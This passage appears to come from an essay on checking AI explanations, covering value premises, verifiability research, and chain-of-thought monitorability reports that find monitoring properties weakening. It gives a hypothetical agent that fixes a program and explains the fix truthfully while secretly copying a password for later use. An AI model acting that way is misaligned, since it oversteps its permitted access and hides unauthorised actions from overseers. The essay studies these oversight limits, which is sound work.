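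A value judgement needs a premise about values. "The shop should keep the branch open, because ten people work there" assumes that the jobs matter more than the losses. A fair derivation would state this assumption, so that a reader who disagrees can see which premise they reject. The reader can also ask whether the model applies the same principle to similar cases, which GPT-5.2 failed to do. No derivation can force someone to accept the premise, whether a model or a person makes the argument.

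There is little direct evidence on how well people can check explanations of these kinds. The closest comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who found that their measure of helpfulness predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in maths and logic, but was less predictive when the reasoning relied on facts.

### Access to the author's thoughts

Crossword solvers work without access to the setter's thoughts because the game is to find the answer from the clue. People who oversee an AI system have no reason to do without information about how it reached its answer.

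The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says overseers should be able to detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A checkable derivation helps mainly with mistakes. Suppose an AI agent repairs a program, explains the repair completely and proves that it works, but also copies a password to use later. Every line of its explanation can be true without revealing to the overseer that it copied the password.

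*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. It says that this will miss some cases and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may not last. OpenAI says that it has relied on chains of thought so far, but that overseers can also look at a model's actions and activations. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. The AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

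Even when a model's explanation is perfectly fair, an overseer is limited by not knowing what the model is doing. But most people who read a model's explanation will never see its raw reasoning or activations. Even Roytburg and colleagues had to leave GPT-5 and other proprietary models out of their comparison, because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning. A patient or a shopkeeper sees no more than that, and few could interpret activations anyway. They need an explanation they can check from the page. They also need someone with more access to look for the copied password, because they can't find it by checking the repair.
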